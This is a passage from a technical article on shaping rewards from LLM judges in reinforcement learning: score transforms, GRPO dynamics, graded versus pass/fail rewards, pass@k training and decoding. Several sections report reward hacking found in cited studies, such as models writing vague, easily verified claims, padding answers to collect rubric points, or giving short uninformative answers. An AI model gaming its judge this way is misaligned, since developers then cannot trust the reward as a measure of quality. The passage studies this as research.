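This matters when the policy cannot tell two prompts apart and has to choose between a cautious answer and a bold one. Suppose the judge gives the cautious answer a 0.6 probability of being acceptable on both prompts, and gives the bold answer 0.99 on one and 0.1 on the other. Training on the mean logit leads to the bold answer, even though the judge rates it as probably unacceptable on one of the two prompts.

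A KL penalty has a similar effect, because the tilted distribution depends on the differences between rewards. The step from 0.1 to 0.6 is ten times as large as the step from 0.95 to 0.999 when the reward is a probability, but only two-thirds as large when the reward is a logit. Changing $\beta$ scales every difference by the same factor, so it cannot turn one spacing into the other.

The log-probability has an unusually simple optimum under the penalty. Substituting it into the tilted distribution gives

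$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, v(y)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1/k$, sampling from the starting model and keeping only outputs that pass $k$ independent votes produces this distribution, if output $y$ passes each vote with probability $v(y)$. For example, a $\beta$ of 0.1 corresponds to passing ten votes.

An auditor can also use a mean log-probability to get a lower bound on the average pass probability. The average of $v$ is at least the exponential of the average of $\log v$, so a mean of −0.05 implies an average pass probability of at least 0.951. The mean logit gives no such bound. B's mean logit of 1.20 corresponds to a probability of 0.77, but B's average probability is only 0.545. The logit also has no upper limit, so an auditor has no maximum to compare a reward curve with.

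### What a threshold does to the question

A threshold function is not strictly increasing. With a threshold of 0.5, outputs with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same reward, so the best set becomes the set of all acceptable outputs. Expected reward then does not favor better outputs within that set, and any preference among them must come from something else, such as a KL penalty.

Choosing the threshold therefore means deciding what counts as acceptable. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how much this can matter for a judge whose "controversial" label developers can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On one benchmark of labelled prompts, the 4-billion-parameter judge had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. On another benchmark, whose labels followed a more permissive policy, it scored 68.3 in strict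 mode and 80.7 in loose mode.

Ties also slow training, because methods such as GRPO compare samples from the same prompt, and a group in which every sample passes or every sample fails provides no signal. The Qwen Team removed training prompts for which all eight sampled responses were safe or all eight were unsafe. With a binary reward, the expected reward still slopes smoothly, so the picture in *What Broke & Why* (2026) of two flat plateaus with a cliff between them applies only to the judge's score.

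Graded scores break these ties, but not always usefully. GRPO usually divides each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Two samples scored 0.980 and 0.981 then get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if one had failed and the other had passed. If the third decimal place is noise, GRPO still trains the model on it as strongly as on the difference between a fail and a pass.

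### Averaging votes

Some judges sample their verdict, so the same text may pass once and fail the next time. Averaging many verdicts gives a precise estimate of each text's pass probability, but this estimate, like any other judge score, has no gradient with respect to the text.

Averaging several votes from the judge reduces noise. For an output that passes 60% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.49 for a single vote and 0.12 for the average of 16. The sampling gradient is correct on average even with one vote per output, so extra votes affect how fast the model trains but not what it is trained towards. If the judge writes only a verdict, the developer can read the pass probability directly. If the judge reasons first, the final token's probability depends on the reasoning it happened to write, so repeated votes are still useful.

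Only the plain average has this property. As the number of votes grows, a majority vote approaches a threshold at 0.5. The logarithm of the vote share is worse, because the reward is minus infinity when every vote fails. With four votes, this happens about 2.6% of the time for an output that passes 60% of the time.

### The same judge, graded or binary

Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer exam questions, with a 7-billion-parameter judge that compared the end of each answer with a reference answer. The reward was either the judge's 0-or-1 verdict or a probability that the answer was correct, computed from the probability of the judge's verdict token. The table shows test accuracy in percent under three versions of the sampling gradient.

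| Training method | Maths, verdict | Maths, probability | Other subjects, verdict | Other subjects, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| RLOO | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |

Su and colleagues suggest that the judge was nearly certain about mathematics, which would make its probability and its verdict almost identical as rewards there. On the other subjects, using the probability helped with two of the three methods. If the judge sampled its verdicts at a temperature of 1, the two rewards had the same average for every output. Any gain would then come from less noise or from how the program rescaled rewards in each batch, not from a better objective.

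They also tried a graded reward without a judge, based on word overlap between the answer and the reference. With REINFORCE, this reward gave a mathematics accuracy of 41.7%, below the untrained model's 43.4%. A simple check for whether the answer contained the reference reached 57.2%.

More evidence supports graded scores in evaluation, where the text is fixed, than in training. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the mean of a judge's score distribution was more accurate than its most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also report in *JudgeMoE* that soft scoring usually does better. During training, however, a policy moves towards text that the judge overrates, and a fixed test set may contain very little of that text.

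Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested the mean score as a training reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions, with judges that scored each answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. They calculated each judge's mean score by weighting each possible score by the probability the judge gave it. They then averaged two judges' mean scores, giving more weight to the judge with the narrower distribution.

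Training with this reward scored 0.330 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. Training on either judge's ordinary ratings alone scored slightly higher, at 0.338 and 0.339. Training on a plain average of whole-number ratings from a different pair of judges scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 for each of those judges alone.

The expected ratings helped only when the program also ignored answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. It gave such answers the group's mean reward, so they had no effect on the update. The score then rose to 0.364, compared with 0.295 for whole-number ratings with the same filter. One of the training judges also graded the test, but the method still ranked first when an unrelated judge regraded the answers.

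Filtering is risky for safety training because, as Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn, it can discard the cases in which one judge correctly flags a danger that the other misses. Training would then not correct a policy that drifts towards such outputs.

### When partial credit goes wrong

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) argue for all-or-nothing rewards. They trained Qwen3-8B to make fewer false statements. Their judge compared a whole answer with retrieved web pages and returned 1 if it found no contradiction. The main alternative, VeriScore, split the answer into claims and returned the share that the pages supported.

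| Training reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality, 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The VeriScore model lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval, which measures how often another model prefers the answers to those of a reference system. It had learned to write vague or irrelevant statements that were easy to support. With the all-or-nothing reward, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

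The two rewards differ in what they measure as well as in form, since one is based on contradictions and the other on support. Two further tests help to separate these causes. When the same judge gave a factuality rating from 0 to 10, the model exploited the judge's preference for certain styles, which suggests that the graded scale caused some of the harm. But making VeriScore binary with a threshold of 0.5 did not prevent the loss of quality, so a binary form is not enough by itself. With a KL weight of 0.001, a model also learned to earn the all-or-nothing reward with short, uninformative answers. Raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this.

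In contrast, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports from a smaller comparison that rewarding the share of supported claims gave marginally better claim-level accuracy than a 0-or-1 reward.

How a reward combines several criteria may matter more than whether each one is scored on a graded scale. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) helped popularise training against lists of criteria, and the usual reward adds up the points for each criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how a model can then offset missing essential advice by adding easy extras. After training on summed points, Qwen3-4B answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that doctors had written for that case.

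Across the test, the model's score on doctors' criteria held out from training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The score was 34.9 when the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, were put into groups that counted only if every criterion in them was met. A version with rewritten groups scored 36.8, and giving those groups partial credit produced a similar score of 36.3. Merging everything into one all-or-nothing group gave 36.9, but in about two-thirds of the sets of sampled answers, every answer then received the same reward. All of these models scored lower than the untrained one.

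### A verdict first, then a score

A hybrid reward can use a verdict to separate acceptable outputs from the rest and a score to rank outputs within each group. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, did this for mathematics, using a program to check the final answer and a reward model to rank the solutions. When the score ranges are set narrowly, rejected solutions score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so no rejected solution can score higher than an accepted one.

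After training on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 62.0% on similar test problems with the hybrid of checker and reward model, 58.3% with the checker alone and 56.4% with the reward model alone. On problems whose answers are hard to check, the figures were 66.3%, 57.1% and 54.6%. Much of the benefit came from ranking the solutions the checker rejected, which provides a training signal even when every attempt fails.

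The method stretches the scores within each group of samples to fill each band. The same solution can therefore earn different rewards in different groups, and the only accepted solution in a group gets the lowest reward in its band. The reward is no longer a fixed function $r(x,y)$ whose maximum bounds the average. A developer can keep the bound by mapping the reward model's scores to each band with one fixed formula.

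The Qwen Team's safety experiment used a fixed formula to set the reward from $h$, a helpfulness score from a separate model. An unsafe response earned the lower of $h$ and −10, a refusal the lower of $h$ and −5, and any other response $h$. On Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, the model without written reasoning scored 9.5 before training, 10.7 after training with this formula, and 8.5 after training for safety alone.

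*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that combines safety and helpfulness scores so that a truly unsafe response earns zero however helpful it is. A safe but useless response also earns close to zero, so the reward barely favors a useless answer over a dangerous one.

### Dividing one verdict among the tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, use the judge's gradient to divide a single verdict among an answer's tokens. For each token $t$ with embedding $e_t$, their program computes

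$$b_t = e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} \log p_{\text{judge}}(z \mid x, y), \qquad r_t = r(x,y)\, \frac{e^{b_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{b_k/\tau}},$$

where $z$ is the judge's verdict and $\tau$ is a temperature. The number $b_t$ estimates how much the token contributed to the verdict, and one backward pass through the judge gives all of them. The shares add up to the original reward. If three tokens have contributions of 2, 1 and 0 and the reward is 1, they receive 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1.

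Training then credits each token with its own share plus those of all later tokens, here 1.00, 0.33 and 0.09. Leaving out earlier shares is harmless in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a later action cannot change an earlier reward. Here a later token can change an earlier token's share, because the judge scores the whole text before the program divides the verdict. If the last token alone determines the verdict but the first gets nearly all the credit, the model learns almost nothing about the last token. The updates therefore no longer follow the gradient of expected reward exactly, but the variational bound still holds because the total reward is still the judge's verdict on actual text.

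The method nevertheless scored 44.5 on HealthBench, compared with 39.5 for ordinary GRPO and 32.2 before training, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy and a frozen copy of it as the judge. In training on two medical datasets, it reached GRPO's final level in a little over half as many steps. When Zhang and colleagues divided the credit using only the size of the gradient, the score was 38.7 or 38.0, depending on how they measured size, slightly below ordinary GRPO.

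### Hard limits and quality scales

For a hard safety limit, a thresholded verdict is usually the best choice. Its average is the pass rate, which is easy for an auditor to read, and no output can score above 1 to offset an unsafe one. The log-probability is a reasonable alternative when nearly every sample fails, because it distinguishes outputs that nearly pass from those that fail badly. It needs a floor, since a single output with a probability of one in a million scores −13.8 and can dominate a batch. The logit is a poor choice because extra confidence about safe outputs can offset unsafe ones.

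Scoring quality on a scale requires a graded reward, such as the probability or the expected rating, and a judge that ranks good outputs reliably. If the judge can tell acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones but not good from excellent, a graded reward mostly rewards the judge's stylistic preferences.

Many applications need both, and the size of the penalty for unsafe outputs then sets how strict the limit is. Suppose safe outputs score between 0 and 1 for quality and unsafe ones score $-c$. If the policy is able to be safe every time, it can earn at least 0. A policy that is unsafe with probability $u$ earns at most $(1-u) - uc$, so without a KL penalty the optimum satisfies

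$$u \leq \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

Keeping unsafe outputs below 1% in this way requires a penalty of about 99. Under GRPO, one unsafe sample in a group of eight would shrink a quality difference of 1 among the others to about 0.03. The model would therefore learn little about quality until unsafe samples became rare.

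## Finding the best output during and after training

Training can reinforce only outputs that the policy samples. If the policy almost never writes the judge's best output, that output may never gain probability, even if it is also the surrogate's optimum. After training, the most obvious method of choosing an output can miss the best one even if the policy writes it often.

### When every sample in a group scores the same

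As noted earlier, GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every sample passes or every sample fails. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, give the probability of this for a prompt with pass rate $p$ and a group of $G$ samples:

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

At a pass rate of 0.1%, about 98% of groups of 16 contain no passes. At 95%, about 44% contain only passes. Most groups are uninformative when the pass rate is below about 4% or above about 96%.

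*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports that a small model answered only 0.08% of school mathematics questions correctly under one prompt format. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer, and a 200-step run would generate 6,400 groups to get about 40 useful ones. A different format raised the success rate to 18.3%, and at that rate 80% of groups would be useful. The formula also fits real training runs fairly well. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked 901 prompts through five GRPO runs and found a correlation of 0.82 between the predicted and observed shares of useful groups.

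Useful groups also differ in how much they contribute. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO's update for a group of $G$ samples with $k$ passes is the average gradient of the passing samples minus that of the failing ones, with the difference multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. In a group of 16, this factor is 0.5 for an even split and 0.24 for a single pass.

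Uninformative groups slow training but do not change the surrogate's optimum. If the program only subtracts the group's mean, the average update still points along the gradient of expected reward. But at a pass rate of 0.1%, only about one group in 63 provides any signal, so the program must generate roughly 1,000 samples for each useful comparison.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several remedies for groups in which every output gets the same reward. The best known, dynamic sampling, discards these groups and draws new ones. This fills the batch with useful comparisons but requires extra samples, and the replacements mostly come from prompts of medium difficulty, so the hardest prompts still contribute almost nothing. Another method, RL-ZVP, keeps these groups and creates a training signal from the policy's uncertainty about each token, but that signal doesn't indicate which output the judge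 would prefer.

A developer can also make passes more common during training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with an added instruction to refuse harmful requests, then removed the instruction for testing. They argue that without such help, the model may answer some prompts unsafely every time. But the instruction can also make every response in a group safe, which may be just as uninformative.

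On 200 harmful prompts, GRPO lowered the share of unsafe responses only from 15.4% to 15.2%, while evolution strategies with a pull towards the starting weights lowered it to 9.9%. Groups with identical scores may have limited GRPO's improvement, but Latif and colleagues did not measure how common they were. The two methods also used different numbers of prompts and samples, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference in results.

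### Judges that barely separate the policy's outputs

A judge with a graded score rarely gives every output in a group the same reward, but its scores can still be too close together for the policy to learn much from them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of the judge's scores across the policy's own outputs for a prompt. For a pass/fail judge, it equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that an output passes.

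They prove that if training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps, the time it needs to raise expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$V^{-1/3},$$

where $V$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. Reducing $V$ by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum ten times as long.

The actual time can grow much faster than Razin and colleagues' minimum. In the earlier two-output example, where only A passes, the slope of expected reward is $p(1-p)$ and $p$ grows at a rate of $p^2(1-p)^2$. A small $p$ therefore takes about $1/(2p)$ units of time to double. If A starts ten times as rare, doubling $p$ takes ten times as long, while the minimum becomes only slightly more than twice as long.

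Their theorem holds however accurately the judge ranks outputs. A judge can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still give nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B with seven different rewards. One was a high-quality reward model that stood in for human preferences, and another kept that model's rankings but moved its scores closer together. The other five were imperfect reward models trained on preference labels from the first model.

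The squeezed reward ranked every pair correctly, yet it improved the true score much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. Across the seven rewards, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the training reward after one pass through the data, and at 0.83 with the increase in the true score. Accuracy on the policy's own outputs correlated at −0.28 with the increase in the true score. This does not mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only seven rewards, and Razin and colleagues included the squeezed one to show that an accurate reward can improve the true score slowly. An average of accuracy and variance predicted the true score best, with a correlation of 0.94.

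Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the judge, so the same judge may separate one model's outputs clearly and give nearly equal scores to another's. Before training, a developer can sample several outputs per prompt from the starting model and check the spread of the judge's scores. If the scores have only been shrunk by a common factor, GRPO reverses the shrinkage when it divides by the standard deviation, but it can't restore distinctions that the judge doesn't make.

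### Getting stuck near the second-best output

The policy's starting probabilities can also slow training. In the simplest case to analyse, every complete output has its own logit. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that exact gradient ascent then converges to the best output, with a shortfall that eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps. Such a policy has no inferior local maximum like the BB trap for independently chosen tokens, but it can still spend a very long time near a worse output.

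Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give an example with three outputs that score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, so its expected reward is 0.149. Each output's logit rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the expected reward:

$$0.01 \times 0.851 \approx 0.009 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.05 \times 0.751 \approx 0.038.$$

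The logit of the second-best output therefore rises more than four times as fast as the best output's. The policy first moves towards the second-best output, which scores 0.9, and ordinary gradient ascent takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. Once the policy nearly always writes that output, the best one has an advantage of only 0.1 and a tiny probability, so its logit hardly moves. An auditor would see the reward climb quickly to about 0.9 and level off, as if training had finished.

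Mei and Osband study a correction that multiplies each output's term in the gradient by

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{advantage} \times (-\log \pi(y))}{\eta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and $\eta$ is a temperature. A rare output with a positive advantage gets a weight near 1, and a rare output with a negative advantage gets a weight near 0. Near a suboptimal output, rare bad outputs are what make the current favourite look better than average. Removing their influence lets the best output catch up much sooner.

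The corrected method's guarantees require a separate logit for every output in every situation. With shared parameters, the method can settle on a suboptimal mixture in at least one constructed case. It still recovered from bad starting points faster than the ordinary gradient in a test on a neural network that classified handwritten digits.

Shared parameters weaken the guarantee for the ordinary gradient too. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies policies whose logits are weighted sums of a few features. Under the paper's conditions, training still ends with nearly all the probability on one output, but that output may not be the best.

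Faster methods can miss the best output when they learn from samples. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) examines how quickly a method commits to an output that it happens to sample repeatedly. Two methods that are faster with exact gradients can commit so quickly that they never sample the best output again. The ordinary softmax gradient commits slowly enough to reach the best output with probability 1, at least when each output has its own logit.

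### Lock-in among equally good outputs

The same arithmetic favours whichever output starts ahead, even if the judge scores its rivals equally. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes the drift between two outputs $i$ and $j$ under exact gradient ascent:

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the advantage of output $i$. Suppose A and B both score 1, C scores 0, and their starting probabilities are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The expected reward is 0.4, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.6. The right-hand side is $0.18 - 0.06 = 0.12$, and A pulls further ahead of B. Solving the equations for the rest of training gives this path:

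| Failure rate (C) | A | B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (start) | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| 1% | 95% | 4% | 24 |
| 0.1% | 98.6% | 1.3% | 74 |

For outputs with equal rewards, the paper overstates the collapse by calling it inevitable and the growth of the ratio exponential. The growth would be exponential only if the difference on the right-hand side stayed constant, but it shrinks as failures become rare. In the table, each tenfold cut in the failure rate only triples the ratio and takes much longer than the one before. If the policy never produced C, the advantages would be zero and the ratio would not change. The KL-penalised optimum keeps A and B at their starting ratio of 3 to 1, although the paper presents the collapse as independent of KL regularisation.

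Even once all outputs pass the judge, random sampling can cause further drift. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* analyses training that gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and subtracts no baseline. Each sampled correct answer then gains probability at the expense of the others. These changes cancel on average, but because sampling is random, the policy tends to drift away from giving correct answers equal probability.

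In one set of experiments, a small network learned to find routes through a graph of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, it kept losing variety after reaching 100% training accuracy, until it gave only one route for each pair of endpoints. Its accuracy on new pairs fell during this phase. Subtracting the group's mean reward would stop this particular drift, because a group would then cause no update when all its samples pass.

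Lock-in, like other losses of variety, does not lower the judge's score on the training prompts, but it can hurt the policy later on problems that only B's approach can solve.

### Correcting for how often an outcome appears

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's probability. In GRPO, the program estimates that probability from the group. If all 16 samples in a group pass, and 12 give answer A while four give answer B, each A sample receives $1/0.75 = 1.33$ and each B sample receives $1/0.25 = 4$. The group's mean is 2, so the update favours B, whereas ordinary GRPO would get no signal from this group.

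The paper tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems that each have many valid answers, and measured the share of them that appeared among the trained model's samples.

| Task | GRPO | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstructing 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean and DNA interactions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The paper also used the method to design molecules, with a program scoring each candidate between 0 and 1. With 10,000 evaluations, the corrected method found 1,580 different molecules scoring above 0.85, compared with 418 for REINVENT, an established method. This result is more relevant to finding the best output than the HypoSpace figures, which measure coverage.

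The correction depends on outcomes repeating within a group. If 16 long answers all have different wording, each has an estimated probability of 1/16, so every reward grows by the same factor and GRPO's normalisation removes the change. A developer therefore has to decide which answers count as the same outcome, for example those that reach the same final answer. The results also varied with the settings. With one floor on the estimated probability, coverage of the causal graphs was 43.9% for groups of 16 and 25.6% for groups of 32.

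### Training for the best of several samples

If a system can generate several outputs and keep the best, training can target that directly. The objective is the expected highest reward among $k$ independent samples:

$$J_k(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, \ldots, y_k \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\max_i r(x, y_i)\Big].$$

The best of $k$ samples scores at least as high as the first one and no higher than the judge's maximum, so $J \leq J_k \leq \max_y r(x,y)$. This makes $J_k$ a tighter lower bound on the maximum than the expected reward $J$. Both reach the maximum when the policy puts all its probability on the best set, so they have the same ideal optimum.

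Mean score and expected best-of-$n$ score can rank imperfect policies differently. Suppose one policy always scores 0.8, and another scores 1 in 10% of samples and 0.5 in the rest. The second policy has a mean of 0.55, but its best of 16 samples averages $1 - 0.5 \times 0.9^{16} \approx 0.91$. Its average best score exceeds 0.8 with nine or more samples.

If something limits how far the policy can concentrate, the choice of $k$ can change which policy is optimal. In the earlier example of an isolated output and a plateau, a policy that produced the isolated output 70% of the time scored 0.7, below the plateau's 0.8. With two samples, it scores $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$ and beats the plateau. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) shows the same shift for a policy that draws a number from a normal distribution of fixed width. The reward rises until the number reaches 1, then drops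 to zero. As $k$ grows, the best mean moves closer to 1, because overshooting matters little if another sample lands just below 1.

For a pass/fail judge, $J_k$ is the earlier pass@k measure, $1-(1-p)^k$. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, write its gradient for one prompt as

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}\, \nabla p.$$

This is the ordinary gradient times a weight. For $k = 16$, the weight is about 15.8 at a pass rate of 0.1%, 1 at about 17%, and 0.08 at 30%. The objective has little left to gain by then, since a policy that passes 30% of the time has a 99.7% chance of at least one pass in 16 tries. *RSPO* (2025) gives a similar example with a pass rate of 50% and $k = 10$, where the chance of ten failures in a row is below one in 1,000. A single sample from such a policy still fails half the time.

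The extra weight on hard prompts increases the effect of a pass on the update when one appears. A group with no pass still gives no information about what would pass, and the extra weight cannot supply it.

A program also has to divide the credit for a group's best score. Giving every sample the group's maximum would reward poor outputs for appearing alongside a good one, a problem that *RSPO* calls "hitchhiking". Walder and Karkhanis instead credit each sample with the amount by which it raises the best score. If four samples score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0 and $k$ is 4, the last one gets 0.4 and the others get nothing. For smaller $k$, their method averages this credit over every set of $k$ samples from the group, which reduces noise. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) notes that with a pass/fail judge, a passing sample gets no weight if the group has fewer than $k-1$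 failures, because every set of $k$ that includes it then contains another pass.

These credits are never negative. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimator whose advantages average to zero, to make training more stable.

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, with different values of $k$. The table shows test success rates in percent.

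| Task | Training objective | One sample | At least one of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | $k=1$ | 22.2 | 42.6 |
| Mathematics | $k=8$ | 20.7 | 48.4 |
| Coding | $k=1$ | 37.7 | 61.0 |
| Coding | $k=8$ | 35.8 | 71.9 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | $k=1$ | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | $k=8$ | 26.7 | 44.5 |

Training for the best of eight made single samples slightly worse in mathematics and coding but much better on the puzzles. Ordinary training had stalled on the puzzles, and the model found a correct answer to only 12% of the training puzzles at any point during training, compared with 84% for $k=8$.

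Barakat and colleagues explain why training for pass@k can make single samples worse. On any one prompt, the pass@1 and pass@k gradients point in the same direction, so the conflict comes from parameters shared across prompts. With $k=16$, a prompt that passes 1% of the time has a weight of 13.8 in the pass@k gradient, while a prompt that passes half the time has a weight of 0.0005. If an update that helps the hard prompt harms the easier one, training for pass@k does almost nothing to prevent the harm.

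Walder and Karkhanis found that lowering $k$ during training largely avoids this drawback. They used $k=8$ for the first 1,500 steps and $k=1$ afterwards. The resulting model did as well as an ordinarily trained model when each had one attempt, and better when each had more than one.

### Searching for one exceptional output

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) trains a model on the problem it has to solve, to find a single exceptional solution rather than improve the model's average performance. The method needs a continuous reward. A pass/fail judge would provide no signal before the first pass, and there would be no reason to continue the search after it.

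*CURIO* (2026) applies test-time training to seven discovery problems, such as packing 26 circles to maximise the sum of their radii. The model writes a program, a computer runs it within a time limit, and a fixed procedure scores the result. Invalid results get a reward of 0. In several tasks the goal is to minimise a number $r$, and the reward is approximately $1/r$, which spreads out the scores of the best solutions. Cutting $r$ from 0.10 to 0.09 raises the reward by about 1, while cutting it from 0.02 to 0.01 raises it by about 50.

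In this kind of search, the final policy matters less than the best output found along the way, so a surrogate gap at the end of training may do no harm. Ordinary training can also store the best output for each training prompt, which takes almost no extra computation because the judge has already scored every sample. An auditor can then compare the stored scores with the final policy's average to identify prompts where the policy produced a better answer during training but did not retain it.

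### Taking an output from the trained policy

A new prompt has no stored answer, so the system has to generate one. Because expected reward is an average, the policy can produce at least one output that scores at or above it, but the system still has to find that output.

Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, can return an output worth less than the expected reward. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. A leads to one output worth 1, and B leads to three equally likely outputs, each worth 0. The expected reward is 0.4, but greedy decoding chooses B and returns an output worth 0. It also misses the most likely complete output, since A's output has probability 0.4 and each of B's has probability 0.2.

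Greedy decoding returns any output that has more than half the probability, because each token of that output must then have a conditional probability above one half. If the judge has one best output, the runner-up scores $D$ less, and the policy's shortfall is below $D/2$, then the bound from the discussion of policy families implies that the best output has more than half the probability, so greedy decoding returns it.

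A high pass rate doesn't guarantee that greedy decoding will pass if the probability is spread over many outputs. For example, a policy might start its answer with one of 33 good tokens, each with a probability of about 2.94%, or with one bad token that has a probability of 3%. Sampled outputs pass 97% of the time, but greedy decoding fails every time because it always picks the bad token.

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ outputs and returns the one that the judge scores highest. Its average score is $J_n$, the objective discussed earlier with $k = n$. The table compares the three methods on four policies. The third is the uneven policy from before, assuming only one of its outputs scores 0.5. The fourth is the earlier policy in which one 500-token output scores 1 and all others score 0.

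| Policy | One sample | Greedy | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.4) scores 1, B (0.6) scores 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.9997 |
| Always scores 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Scores 1 in 10% of samples, otherwise 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 500 tokens, each 99.9% likely to be correct | 0.61 | 1 | above 0.9999 |

Greedy evaluations can also give inconsistent results. Latif and colleagues ran two on the same models with the same recorded settings. In one, the GRPO model's unsafe rate was 3.0 percentage points above the starting model's, and in the other it was 5.5 points below. They based their main results on eight samples per prompt instead. In any case, an auditor should test the decoding method that users will get, because a safe greedy answer is weak evidence that the other outputs sampling can produce are safe.

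Best-of-$n$ avoids the problem of low reward variance because it uses only the judge's ranking, so a score lead of 0.001 works as well as a lead of 0.5. Razin and colleagues prove that a judge with perfect rankings is always optimal for this method, even though such a judge can make training extremely slow. With a pass/fail judge, best-of-$n$ can find an output that passes, but if several pass, it has no basis for choosing among them.

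Drawing several samples can also recover much of the reward lost to a KL penalty. In the earlier three-output example with $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy produces the best output about 3% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.70. The best of 16 samples has an average reward of about 0.88, which cuts the gap to the best output's reward from 0.30 to 0.12. At $\beta = 0.05$, 16 samples include the best output 99.8% of the time. Sampling alone is much less effective if the best output is very rare. If its probability is 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of finding it.

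Each answer then requires $n$ generations and $n$ calls to the judge. Barakat and colleagues point out that many systems still need a good first sample, because this delay is too long or because they have no reliable judge for some prompts. Such systems should finish training with $k=1$. Where repeated sampling is practical, Walder and Karkhanis's results support training with a $k$ close to the number of samples the system will draw. A larger $n$ raises the selected output's judge score, but it also makes a flawed judge more likely to pick an output that it overrates.

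## Comparing the surrogate's gap with the judge's errors

Longer training and better search bring a policy closer to the judge's best set, but this helps users only if the outputs in that set are good. Two rates describe a pass/fail judge's accuracy: the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of good outputs it passes, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of bad outputs it passes. The harm from the judge's errors also depends on whether it repeats them every time it reads the same text.

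### Random errors

Suppose that every good output passes with probability TPR and every bad one with probability FPR, with a fresh draw at each reading. If a policy writes good outputs with probability $g$, its expected reward is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot g + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-g) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\, g.$$

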